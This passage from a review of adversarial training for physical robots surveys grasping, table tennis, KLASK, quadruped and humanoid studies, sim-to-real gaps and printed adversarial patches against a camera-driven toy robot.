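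None of the physical experiments above varied both. The 2021 camera test used three budgets but only one network and one training method, and the 2022 follow-up varied all of these without running the robot. A physical test would also need many more trials than the ten per task in *STRONG-VLA*, because distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 60% takes roughly 80 undisturbed trials per controller.

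## What happened when robots were trained against physical opponents?

Few robots have been trained against a physical opponent. In the best-documented case, a two-armed robot called Baxter learned to pick up objects while an adversary tried to make it drop them (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, *Supervision via Competition*, 2016). The attacks made Baxter better at ordinary grasping, whereas adversarial training had made the person-following robot worse at its ordinary job.

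### An adversary in the other arm

A robot that teaches itself to grasp needs an automatic way to tell success from failure. A force sensor in the gripper can detect whether the fingers have closed on something, but it also registers success when they barely hold a bottle by its edge, so the robot learns to repeat grasps that are likely to slip. Pinto and colleagues added an adversary to expose these weak grasps by shaking the object loose or pulling it away.

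For each candidate spot in a camera image, the grasping network estimated the chance of success at 18 gripper angles, from 0° to 170°. The robot then closed its fingers at one of these spots and angles. If the grasp held, a second network used an image of the gripped part to estimate how likely each available attack was to dislodge the object. One version of this adversary shook the arm holding the object, and another used the robot's other arm to grip the object and pull.

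The objective for the two networks is

> min over Wᵖ of [ Lᵖ − α · min over Wᵃ of Lᵃ ]

where Wᵖ and Wᵃ are the parameters of the grasping network and the adversary. Lᵖ is 0 if the robot picks the object up and 1 if it fails. Lᵃ is 0 if the attack dislodges the object and 1 if the object stays in the hand. The weight α sets how much the attacks count. The adversary lowers its own loss by knocking objects loose, so the grasping network has to hold them firmly enough to keep that loss high.

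In practice, the grasping network learned to predict a score for each grasp:

> score = 0 if the grasp failed, and 1 − α · max over u of Φ(s, u) if it held

Φ(s, u) is the adversary's estimate of the chance that attack u will dislodge an object held as shown in image s. If α were 0.5, a grasp with an estimated 0.9 chance of breaking would score 0.55, and one with an estimated 0.1 chance would score 0.95.

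The score uses the adversary's estimate for its best attack, whether or not the object fell. A grasp that survives one shake by luck can therefore still score badly. The physical attacks supply the data that keep this estimate accurate. The method of Nie and colleagues lacks such data because it never sends its worst-case commands to a motor.

Training against the shaking adversary went like this:

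1. The grasping network learned from 40,000 attempts that an earlier project had recorded without an adversary.
2. The robot grasped objects and gave each one it held a random shake. The adversary learned from the results, and the grasping network then learned from the scores.
3. The robot grasped again, and the adversary applied its most promising shake to each object the robot held. The new data updated the adversary first and the grasping network second.
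4. The robot repeated step 3 with the updated networks.

The snatching adversary then took over, starting with the grasping network that had trained against shaking.

| | Shaking | Snatching |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 | 2 |
| Grasps attempted | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Grasps that held | 2,400 | 700 |
| Objects dislodged by the adversary | 500 | 200 |

The adversary dislodged 21% of the objects it shook and 29% of those it tried to snatch. But 7,900 grasps failed before any attack, compared with 700 drops under attack. The adversary therefore caused only about 8% of all failures, so attacking this robot was not much more destructive than letting it practise alone. Pinto and colleagues attribute the low grasping success rate to exploration, because the robot deliberately tried many grasps besides the ones it rated best.

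### Better grasps, except for one tool

In the test, the robot had ten attempts to grip each of ten new objects and lift it 30 cm, with no adversary interfering. For comparison, Pinto and colleagues trained a network without an adversary on 56,000 grasps, slightly more than the 51,000 used to train the final adversarial network.

| Training | Low grip force | Full grip force |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 68% |
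| Shaking, round 1 | 43% | – |
| Shaking, round 2 | 52% | – |
| Shaking, round 3 | 58% | 80% |
| Then snatching, round 1 | 55% | – |
| Then snatching, round 2 | 65% | 82% |

In the full-force tests, the robot also had rubber on its fingers and examined ten times as many spots in each image, so grip force alone doesn't explain the higher rates in that column.

Each figure is based on 100 attempts. The first round's drop below the comparison network and the last two points at full force could easily be due to chance. The overall gains, from 47% to 65% and from 68% to 82%, are less likely to be, although they come from only ten objects.

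Pinto and colleagues also argue that attacks make each trial more informative. They report that 6,000 adversarial examples raised the low-force rate to 52%, while 16,000 extra grasps without an adversary raised it to only 47%. That five-point difference is too small to be conclusive, but the 65% rate after all five rounds supports the same conclusion. If this finding holds more widely, attacks could reduce total wear by shortening training, even though each attack adds some wear.

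At full force, adversarial training made five of the ten objects easier for the robot to pick up, left four unchanged, and made the hand tool harder. The robot lifted the tool in all ten attempts before training but in only six afterwards. At low force, the tool was difficult even before training, with four successes before and three after.

One possible reason is that the robot's grip was weak when the adversary attacked it. A grasp that slips at low force scores badly in training even if it would hold at full force, so the network may have learned to avoid a good way of holding the tool. Whatever the cause, a workshop that mostly handles tools like this one would have been better off with the original network, even though the new one had a higher average.

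Ordinary performance improved for the gripper but fell for the person-following robot, most likely because the gripper's original training labels were less accurate. The gripper's sensor often labelled weak grasps as successes, and the attacks corrected those labels. The camera images of gestures already had correct labels, so attacks on them had no such errors to fix.

### Why the attacks were tolerable

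The adversary could choose where to attack but not how hard. It had 15 possible shakes, made up of five hand orientations and three directions, and 36 possible snatches, made up of nine grip points and four angles. Every shake had a frequency of 2 Hz and an amplitude of 25 mm. If the motion was a smooth wave, the peak acceleration was

> (2π × 2)² × 0.025 ≈ 3.9 m/s²

or about 0.4 times the acceleration of gravity. No amount of learning could make the adversary shake the arm harder than that.

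Such gentle shakes would rarely break a strong grip, so Pinto and colleagues cut the gripper's force from 35 to 7 newtons while they collected the adversarial data. Suppose an object has a mass of 0.35 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.3. Two fingers that each press with 7 newtons can support 2 × 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 newtons. The object weighs 3.4 newtons, so it stays in the hand at rest, but it slips when an upward shake raises the load to 4.8 newtons. At 35 newtons, the fingers can support 21 newtons, and the shake would have to be about 13 times as hard to dislodge the object.

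Weakening the controller's grip thus had the same effect as strengthening the adversary, but did not put larger forces on the machine. The object would release about 1 joule if it fell from 30 cm, compared with about 220 joules for the falling humanoid in the earlier example.

The task also had no closed control loop that an attack could destabilise. The robot chose a grasp and closed its fingers, then the adversary acted while the grip stayed fixed. Pinto and colleagues describe this as a single-step repeated game. A bad outcome ended the attempt and could not feed into the next command.

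These protections don't transfer easily to a walking robot, because it acts in a closed loop and can itself fall. Pinto and colleagues report no damage to Baxter, which is consistent with the modest forces, but they also don't say whether any parts wore out or needed repair.

### Real arms with simulated training

Other studies combine an adversary with a robot arm, but they used physical hardware only for testing or not at all. In Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020), *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, a KUKA arm had to separate an S-shaped object from an O-shaped one without a collision. The adversary first moved the arm into a difficult position, and the controller then took over without further interference.

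At each step, the adversary's reward was

> r = −V(s′)

where V(s′) is the critic's estimate of the return that the controller could still collect from the new position s′. The adversary therefore earned its reward for reaching a position that looked difficult, before the controller had failed at anything. Laux and colleagues wanted an automatic source of hard starting positions because having a person set up the objects after every trial slows training on a real robot. Both features would be useful on hardware, although the adversary could still cause a collision on the way to a difficult position.

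The researchers trained every policy in simulation, for 10,000 episodes each. They estimate that training on a real robot usually allows only tens or hundreds of episodes. They used the real arm only for 120 test runs. On the real arm, policies trained with the adversary separated the objects 42% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions, compared with 10% for ordinary training. The 42% has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the physical result is weak evidence by itself, but policies trained with the adversary also did better in the simulated tests (40% against 17%).

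The adversary in the tested version controlled the arm for only one step. Laux and colleagues suggest that longer attacks wasted time on positions where the objects were already apart. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep attacks small, but the experiment provides no evidence about how 10,000 such episodes would affect a real arm.

*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) trained a simulated robot against human adversaries. Twenty-five participants watched a virtual Baxter robot grasp an object and pressed keys to pull the object in one of six directions. The experimenters told them to make the robot fail as often as possible but did not tell them it was learning from them. Each person trained the robot on one object for about ten minutes.

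The robot scored 1 if it kept the object, 0 if it never grasped it, and 1 − α if the person pulled it away. This score had to use the actual outcome, unlike the real Baxter's, because the robot had no access to the person's estimate of which pull would work. Duan and colleagues fixed the force for each object so that a pull would break an unstable grasp but not a stable one.

| Training | Success without a disturbance | Success after a random disturbance |
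|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47% | 26% |
| Simulated adversary | 59% | 47% |
| Human adversary | 67% | 47% |

These are averages over the five objects. Most of the benefit came from a bottle and a stick, which the robot could easily pick up without holding them securely. For one nut-shaped object, all three kinds of training gave nearly the same result.

Duan and colleagues had expected people to beat the simulated adversary because people understand how objects behave, but the difference was not statistically significant. A news release from USC Viterbi, the engineering school where the work took place, reports a much larger advantage for people, with 52% success against 28%. The results for the 25 participants don't support such a gap.

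Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that he hoped to have the system on a real arm within a year. He also pointed out that a person who simply breaks the gripper teaches the robot nothing. Nobody could break the gripper in the simulation, so the study tested the value of human attacks but not their physical risk.

In *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025), people physically disturbed the scene and changed the instructions while an operator controlled a real robot remotely. A model then learned to imitate the recorded demonstrations. The operator could respond sensibly to the disturbances, so the learning policy never controlled the robot during an attack it might have failed to handle.

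### Table tennis, where the attack is a ball

In table tennis, an opponent can play aggressively without touching the robot. The ball weighs 2.7 grams and carries about 0.1 joules at 9 metres per second, the speed of a hard amateur shot. A professional can hit it three times as fast, which raises the energy to about 1 joule, but the robot's own movement as it tries to reach the ball is more dangerous than the ball.

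*Robotic Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abelian and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google DeepMind system that mounts an industrial arm on rails. The rails can carry the arm at 2 metres per second, and its joints can turn at up to 420 or 600 degrees per second, depending on the model. An early prototype used small hobby motors, but repeated swings and ball impacts stripped their gears, which was a major reason the team switched to industrial machines.

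The industrial arm brought a different problem. Its built-in safety controller froze the arm when it detected a collision, predicted that a joint would go too far, or found that a command demanded too much torque. At best, this interrupted an experiment. At worst, a joint ended up out of range and somebody had to recalibrate the arm by hand. D'Ambrosio and colleagues therefore tried to prevent emergency stops as well as collisions:

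- A simple simulator ran alongside the real robot and checked every command. If the simulated arm touched an obstacle, a virtual force pushed it away, and the real arm received the corrected command. The simulated obstacles were larger than the real ones, and extra obstacles blocked dangerous areas.
- Another program predicted each joint's position 250 milliseconds ahead and reduced its speed if it was about to pass its limit.
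- Lower force limits in the safety simulator made commands that demanded too much torque less likely.

In testing, the safety simulator failed to stop the arm from getting caught between the table and the rails. The team then barred the paddle from going below table height, which also prevented the robot from scooping up low balls. An opponent that learned to win points could exploit this by playing low balls, and the robot could not learn the obvious defence.

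This equipment protected the robot mainly while it ran policies that had been trained in simulation, typically over 60 million episodes. Policies could also be fine-tuned on the real robot. In one set of tests, a machine threw more than 22,500 balls, and someone had to visit the robot only once, when tape came loose and balls escaped. Google Research's *Table Tennis* describes a policy that learned on the physical robot by aiming balls at chosen targets until it was as accurate as amateur players. Neither the ball machine nor the targets were trained to make the robot fail.

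In a later DeepMind project, the robot's opponent also learned. Popular Science's *Google set up two robotic arms for a game*, published in 2025, describes two robot arms that played each other. They first learned to keep a rally going. The researchers then instructed each arm to win points, and their learning deteriorated. The arms picked up new tactics but forgot old ones, and many rallies ended quickly because one arm hit a shot that the other could not return.

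Human opponents helped because they kept the ball in play and exposed the robots to more kinds of shots. The robots eventually won 45% of 29 games against people. An opponent that ends every rally immediately gives a learner little to learn from, as the strongest adversary did in Li and colleagues' simulations. The forgetting also fits the earlier inference that a changing opponent makes old data less useful, though Popular Science reports no measurements that could test this explanation.

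The account mentions no damage and doesn't specify how much learning took place on the physical arms. Robotic Gizmos' *DeepMind's Self Improving Table Tennis Robots*, a short post on a gadget blog, reports that the first, cooperative stage took place in simulation. The project is therefore better evidence that two learning robots can safely play each other on physical hardware than that they can do most of their learning there.

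Despite its title, Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes a robot football policy that trained in a simulator by playing recent versions of itself. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026) also had two robots play each other in simulation, where they exchanged up to 25 shots in a row, but this was a test of a finished policy. The paper leaves learning through such play to future work.

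Robots now compete in physical tournaments. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that humanoids from twelve teams played table tennis in Beijing in August 2026. *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a Sony robot sometimes beats elite human players. But a match tests what a robot has already learned, and even a winning robot may have learned everything in simulation.

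### Learning under real pushes

Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot learned under physical attack, updating its policy while the researchers pushed it with a pole. It learned a model of its own motion from experience and used the model to practise, so data from one real fall could improve its response to many predicted ones. It also trained without resets, so people did not have to approach it after every fall.

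However, a low four-legged robot does not fall far. The result supports using moderate pushes on a small robot that can get up by itself, which is very different from having a learned adversary attack a full-sized humanoid.

Besides this robot and Baxter, the physical cases include the pendulum with a second motor and the small humanoid that a robot arm supported and perturbed. Kobayashi's four-legged robot also learned on hardware, but its disturbances came from software. Games such as table tennis and KLASK, a magnetic tabletop game for which researchers have built a robotic platform, also provide opponents that can do little direct damage. None of these cases involves training a heavy machine against an adversary that is free to find the most damaging attack.

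These cases are too few to establish that the method is safe. If each project had a one in four chance of serious damage, four projects in a row would still avoid it about 32% of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The published record is also likely to favour successes, because a laboratory whose robot learns to resist attacks has a result to publish, while one whose robot breaks in the first week may not. If every laboratory whose robot broke gave up without publishing, the literature would contain only projects without serious damage, however high the real risk was.

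## How far can a simulated adversary replace a real one?

A simulated adversary can topple a robot thousands of times without damaging any hardware. In the best physical tests so far, policies trained this way also performed better on real machines. The method fails when the simulator leaves out something that matters on hardware, such as motor delay, because neither the adversary nor the controller can learn about it.

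### What simulation saves

Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026), in *KlaskTron*, describe a robotic version of KLASK, a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a striker and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. Two motorised gantries replace the players' hands, and each policy sends 50 commands a second. The simulator runs thousands of games at once on one graphics processor and gets through 20 million steps in about 12 minutes. One physical table would need

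> 20,000,000 / 50 = 400,000 seconds ≈ 111 hours

or more than four and a half days of nonstop play. Simulation is therefore about 555 times as fast.

A laboratory could spare five days for a single run, but researchers rarely train only once. Ramachandran and colleagues compared three reward schemes and three ways of choosing opponents. At 20 million steps each, those six runs would occupy the table for four weeks.

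The table would also wear. Games against a person lasted 31 seconds on average, and the robot struck or blocked the ball about 12 times per game. At that rate, 111 hours of play would contain about 12,800 games and 158,000 contacts. The platform completed more than 30 games in a row without a hardware failure, but 30 games of that length take only 16 minutes.

KLASK is an easy case because nothing heavy can fall. At the rates in the earlier repair example, a humanoid trained against an adversary would need about 51 repairs over 12,800 episodes.

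In training, KlaskTron's policy played against earlier versions of itself, most often recent ones. Training became unstable when the policy faced only its best earlier version, which Ramachandran and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety.

### Early adversaries that stayed in simulation

In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues tried to keep simulated attacks physically plausible. An attack on a photograph can change each pixel separately, but a robot's state consists of angles and speeds with different units and limits. Their attacks could only move the robot into states it could really occupy, and could only change properties such as mass and friction to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. Within these limits, the attack pushed the policy towards larger commands, which can cause instability.

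Mandlekar and colleagues tested training policies with attacks on four simulated tasks, but not on a real robot. The resulting policies coped better with changed mass and friction than ordinary policies did. But random changes gave much of the same benefit, and the researchers considered it unclear whether choosing the changes adversarially added much. Results also varied so widely that they trained 15 policies of each type and compared only the best ones, which hides how often the method failed.

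*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an adversary that looks for rare disasters. In a driving simulator, the controller and the adversary took turns at full control of a car. Each had several critics and rated an action *a* in state *s* by

> controller: Q(s, a) − λ · Var[Q(s, a)]
> adversary: Q(s, a) + λ · Var[Q(s, a)]

where Q is the average estimate of that side's own critics, Var measures how much those critics disagree, and λ sets how much the disagreement counts. The controller avoided actions with uncertain results, while the adversary sought them out. The resulting controller crashed much less often than controllers trained without an adversary. But when the adversary took part from the start, the controller never earned any reward, so the researchers let it learn to drive first.

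### Attacks that carried over to a real quadruped

Shi and colleagues learned attacks in simulation and then tried some of them on a real ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They first simulated a simple walking controller and an adversary that could push the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. For comparison, they ran four standard push tests within the same limits: a constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and short impacts. The learned adversary toppled the robot every time, while the standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials.

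Random tests estimate how often random pushes make a robot fall, so they easily miss a rare sequence that always causes a fall. Suppose the robot falls only after a particular sequence of ten pushes, each in one of four directions. Random pushing would produce that sequence in about one attempt in a million (4¹⁰ ≈ 1,050,000).

People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an adversary limited to five changes a second needed 1.4 seconds. It also made the robot fall more violently, rolling at 5.0 radians per second compared with at most 2.8 for the human attackers. On hardware, such an adversary would probably do more damage per fall than a person with a pole.

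The next target was a controller that had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the robot's speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify its orientation readings by up to 3° and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. Within these limits, no single kind of attack toppled the simulated robot, but any two together did.

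The team left pushes out of the real-robot test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. On flat ground, the simulated and real robots both lost their balance under altered commands and orientation errors of up to 3°, but neither did when the errors were limited to 2°. The researchers stopped the real robot just before it fell, to protect it. The match at both error limits is better evidence for the simulator's accuracy than one successful attack would be, because a simulator that made the robot much too fragile would probably have shown a fall at 2° as well. The orientation errors were also realistic in size, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° during ordinary walking.

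Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the learned adversary in 5% of cases. A new adversary could not topple the simulated robot under the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood the new attack while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but stayed upright with the retrained one. Retraining had little effect on ordinary walking, changing the average error in following speed commands by no more than 0.008 metres per second.

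The physical results are individual demonstrations without success rates. They show that a simulated attack, and a defence learned against it, can transfer to a real robot, but not how reliably. They also do not show whether attacks by physical contact transfer as well as false readings do.

### Choosing when to attack a humanoid

A later study does give success rates. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their adversary could falsify sensor readings and the robot's map of the ground, alter its commands and change the strength of its motors. It also had to pay for each attack. Its objective was to maximise

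> E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] − λ Σₜ bₜ

where R rewards falls, tilting and shaking, bₜ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the price of an attack. In one simulated example, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and made it fall with a few attacks as it began to climb stairs.

The comparison policy was trained with domain randomisation, which varied the same quantities as the adversary, at random and within the same limits. Any advantage of the adversary therefore came from better-chosen attacks rather than larger ones. In simulation, the randomised policy succeeded 94.4% of the time under random disturbances but never under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded 97.4% of the time under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attack.

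On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues ran each policy 20 times on each kind of ground.

| Ground | Random disturbances in training | Selective attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, the randomised policy failed 36 of its 100 trials and the adversarially trained one failed 10. The differences on slopes and stairs are hard to explain by chance, but the difference on grass (16 successes against 19) could easily be luck. In a separate test with a 48-second dance, the randomised policy lost its balance after 26 seconds and the adversarially trained one finished.

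This is the strongest physical evidence here that simulated attacks can partly replace real ones. In these trials the robot faced slippery and uneven ground, but nobody attacked it, so the results support adversarial training more as preparation for ordinary difficulties than as protection against a deliberate opponent.

### A budget that makes the robot timid

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies against an adversary that attacked at every step. As they made the attacks stronger, these policies became worse at walking undisturbed, eventually worse than the randomised policy. Policies trained against selective attacks of the same strength declined less. They suggest that a policy under constant attack learns to move defensively all the time, while one attacked only in vulnerable moments learns to handle those moments.

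Too few attacks were also a problem. In a whole-body control task, raising the attack penalty λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the trained policy because the adversary stopped wasting attacks. Raising it to 10 made the policy worse because the adversary hardly attacked at all.

Both effects appeared in simulation. Shi and colleagues also warn that too many adversarial cases can make a controller overly conservative, so they used only 5%, but they report no experiment with larger shares. Nobody ran the constantly attacked humanoid policy on the real G1, so it is still only a prediction that the policy would be overly conservative on hardware.

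### When the simulator is wrong

A controller can earn a high return by using a movement that works only because the simulator is wrong. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a review of transfer from simulation to real robots, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) warn that running such a controller on real hardware can endanger the robot and anyone near it.

Adversarial training can make this worse, as the one-variable loop from earlier illustrates. Suppose the simulated plant is that loop, with the controller u = −kx, but the real motor acts one step late. Without an attack, the real deviation then follows

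> x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) − k x(t−1)

For the gains below, the real loop oscillates, and the amplitude is multiplied by √k at each step. An adversary that times its pushes to the loop's delay, with w = −ℓx(t−1), makes the oscillation grow when k + ℓ exceeds 1.

| Controller | Gain k | Margin in the simulator | Real factor per step, no attack | Gain a timed attack needs on the real loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
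| Best for random noise | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Moderate guard | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Strongest guard | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.05 | none |

Each increase in the guard's strength makes the controller safer in the simulator but easier to destabilise on the real machine, where the strongest guard is unstable even without an adversary. Its oscillation doubles about every 15 control steps, or three quarters of a second at 20 commands a second. More training against the simulated adversary would not reveal the problem, because the simulated motor has no delay to exploit.

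An adversary might also exploit errors in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simplified models of contact can produce spurious forces. If an adversary learned to trigger such a force under a robot's foot, the controller would train against a danger that doesn't exist. This risk is hypothetical, since none of the hardware studies here traced a simulated attack to a spurious force. The closest evidence is that Shi and colleagues' first adversaries switched abruptly between the largest allowed errors in opposite directions, unlike the errors they measured on a real robot. They solved this by penalising abrupt changes. The problem was that the limits on the attack were too loose, and the simulated physics may have been correct.

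### Weaknesses the adversary never finds

A simulator that omits motor delay limits which attacks the adversary can discover. Shi and colleagues showed the effect of a similar limit in simulation. They let an adversary push the robot towards one side only, retrained the controller against it, and then let a new adversary push in both directions. The new adversary toppled the robot again, mainly by pushing it in the direction the first adversary was not allowed to.

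The same reasoning applies to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, although here the evidence is indirect. Aljalbout and colleagues list many of them, including flexible parts, worn gears, motors that change as they heat up and hidden filters in the motor electronics. Batteries are a good example. A motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops when the motors draw a lot of current, so a robot may be weakest just when it needs a strong movement to recover from a push. If the simulated battery's voltage never drops, the adversary can't find this weakness.

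An adversary with the wrong reward can miss even a weakness that the simulator contains. When Shi and colleagues used the usual minimax reward, the adversary made the robot walk badly but didn't make it fall. A walking reward contains many penalties, for example for missing the commanded speed, and these stop accumulating when the robot falls. If the controller loses one point for each step of bad walking, the adversary gains more from 100 such steps than from a fall at step 10. An adversary rewarded directly for falls, tilting, shaking and overloaded joints made the robot fall. Other reward weights produced attacks that made the robot hit its own leg or exceed a knee motor's torque limit, so researchers can look for several kinds of damage without damaging a real robot.

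### How widely the protection extends

A controller that resists one adversary may still fail when something else changes. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RobustRLlib*. They trained policies with 20 learning methods, froze them and ran them in altered simulators. In the main comparison, which used 220 alterations, robust methods beat ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points for the mildest changes to 5.1 for the largest, on a scale where 100 is a reference score for good performance.

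The disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. A method that trains against false sensor readings also led when the testers tampered with commands, and one that randomises physical properties also led when commands arrived late. Delay was especially damaging for a one-legged hopper, where even the strongest methods lost about two thirds of their score when commands arrived one or two steps late. Combining several kinds of change did more damage than any one alone.

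A robot can also score well in simulation while behaving in ways that would damage a real machine. In a simulated drawer-opening task, an arm trained with domain randomisation succeeded 99.6% of the time but exceeded the allowed strain on its joint limits in every episode. An arm trained with SPiDR, which adds a safety cost where randomised simulators' predictions of what will happen next differ, had the same success rate and stayed within the allowed strain in 84% of episodes.

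All of these results come from simulation, and the ranking may differ on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a way to check this directly by running several policies in both settings and calculating the correlation between their scores. If the correlation is low, a policy's resistance to a simulated adversary is weak evidence of whether it is the best one to put on the robot.

### Why the first KlaskTron policies failed

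In the first version of KlaskTron's simulator, the motors responded to commands in an idealised way. Ramachandran and colleagues added domain randomisation, but the policies failed immediately on the real table because they sent commands that the physical motors couldn't carry out.

The team then recorded how the real motors responded and trained a small neural network to predict the next velocity from the last ten velocities and commands. Ten steps cover a fifth of a second, so the network can learn the delay between a command and its effect. Its typical error on new recordings was 0.013 metres per second, or about 3% of the fastest speed the policy could command along either axis. Policies trained in the simulator with this network and without randomisation worked on the real table without further training.

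The experiment doesn't test whether a learned motor model beats domain randomisation. The paper lists friction, the bounciness of collisions and the mass of the ball as the randomised quantities, none of which concerns the motors. The first policies had therefore practised on many different boards with the same unrealistic motors. A fair comparison would also randomise the motors' delay and strength.

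Aljalbout and colleagues say domain randomisation has contributed to successes elsewhere, in walking robots, skilled robot hands and champion-level drone racing. They recommend first making the simulator as accurate as possible, then using methods such as randomisation or adversarial training to cope with the remaining errors. KlaskTron fits that advice, since varying the simulated ball could not make up for an inaccurately simulated motor.

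The policy also had modest success on the real table. It scored consistently against stationary and randomly moving opponents but lost nine of ten games to a recreational human player. Its striker often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. The main physical cause was the magnetic link, which lets the striker lag about 0.4 centimetres behind the carriage under the board when the carriage changes direction. An opponent could exploit this lag by forcing frequent changes of direction.

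### Gentle data first, attacks afterwards

The real recordings for the motor model took 12.5 minutes according to the main text of *KlaskTron*, or 23.2 minutes according to its appendix. Either way, this is less than half a percent of the 111 hours that 20 million steps would take on the table. The motors followed scripted circles, diagonals and random paths, with no opponent and no learning policy. All of the competitive training happened in simulation. Other laboratories could follow the same order:

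1. Move the real machine along safe, scripted paths and record its commands and responses.
2. Fit a model of the motors and check it on recordings that it has not seen.
3. Put the model into the simulator, and train the controller and the adversary there.
4. Freeze the controller and test it on the real machine.

This would remove most of the training-time harm, because the real machine never has to fail in order to supply data.

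For the second step, Aljalbout and colleagues describe a simple measure called replay error. The researcher feeds the recorded commands into the simulator and compares the resulting states with the real ones:

> replay error = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ s_sim(t) − s_real(t) ‖²

A low error means the simulator reproduces those recordings. It is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy in states the recordings never reached, and an adversary is likely to push the robot into those states.

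The recorded movements therefore have to be fast but harmless. Ramachandran and colleagues recorded commands of up to 0.7 metres per second, although the policy could later command only 0.4 along each axis, so the model learned where the motors reach their limits. For a walking robot, researchers could hang the body from a frame and drive the legs hard without risking a fall. But a leg in the air doesn't carry the weight it would in a stumble, so the motor model might still be wrong about stumbles, where its accuracy matters most.

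One possible safeguard is to keep the adversary within the region where the model is reliable, so that it can't exploit poor predictions elsewhere. Ramachandran and colleagues trained eight copies of their motor model from different random starting points and found that the copies' predictions agreed closely on the test paths. A trainer could measure the disagreement between such copies during an attack, as SPiDR does with its simulators, and reduce the adversary's reward where the disagreement is large. This penalty would not expose errors that all the copies share. For instance, if the motors never became hot during the recordings, all eight copies could predict the same wrong torque for a hot motor.

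Aljalbout and colleagues report that, for ordinary control, a learned model that is accurate near successful behaviour can be more useful than one that is equally accurate everywhere. But an adversary drives the robot away from successful behaviour, so a simulator tuned this way would be least accurate in the situations the adversary creates.

To teach a robot to stay upright, the simulator must be accurate up to the point where the robot can no longer recover, but it doesn't have to predict how the fall ends. Shi and colleagues located that point for one attack, between 2° and 3° of orientation error, by running simulated attacks on the real robot and stopping it before it hit the floor. Recordings of gentle runs alone could not have confirmed that the simulator placed that point correctly.

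## Can the attack be simulated while the machine is real?

Shi and colleagues used software to feed false orientation readings to their four-legged robot, and the real robot lost its balance. Other setups simulate more of the experiment, so an attack can damage less real equipment.

| Arrangement | Real | Simulated | What an attack can still break |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signals in a real robot | Robot and surroundings | The disturbance | The robot and anyone near it |
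| Virtual traffic around a real car | Car and road | Other road users | The car, its occupants and anything beside the road |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Control equipment | The plant | The control equipment |
| Learned video model | The policy's software | Robot and surroundings | Nothing |

### False signals in a real robot

A computer can add exactly 3° to an orientation reading, repeat the attack in the next trial and stop it within one control step, which a person pushing the robot with a pole can't do. Kobayashi disturbed a real four-legged robot in this way while it learned, using virtual forces in the control software. But a fall does the same damage whether the attack that caused it was simulated or physical.

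In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Pan, Xiao and colleagues describe what they believed to be the first attack on a physical robot controlled by deep reinforcement learning. Their toy robot, an Anki Vector, had learned to drive around a closed playground using its camera, with a reward of 3 points for moving forward and −10 for a collision. They computed a pattern designed to make the policy choose its worst action, then printed it and mounted it in the robot's view rather than injecting it as a signal.

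When the patch was directly ahead, the attack succeeded in 55% of trials if the attackers knew the network's parameters and in 50% if they could only query it. It succeeded in 29–48% of trials when the patch was to the side, above or below. The robot was small and already trained, so the experiment shows that such attacks work on hardware but doesn't show the consequences of training against them.

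Pan and colleagues tested software alterations to images only in simulators, where the effect was larger. In a driving game, changing each pixel by at most 5% of its range cut the policy's return from 571 to about 12. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a printed attack also has to work despite inexact colours, camera noise and imprecise mounting. Tests that alter images in software can therefore overstate what someone without access to the robot's software could do.

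An adversary attacking a real robot also has limited time to compute each alteration. The attack on the driving game needed 14,112 queries to the policy for each image. A simulator can pause during this calculation, but against a robot that receives 20 commands a second, the adversary would have to make about 282,000 queries a second. Pan and colleagues found a method that needs less computation. It computes one alteration from the first 60 images and reuses it on all later ones. The return still fell to about 27.

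### A real car in virtual traffic

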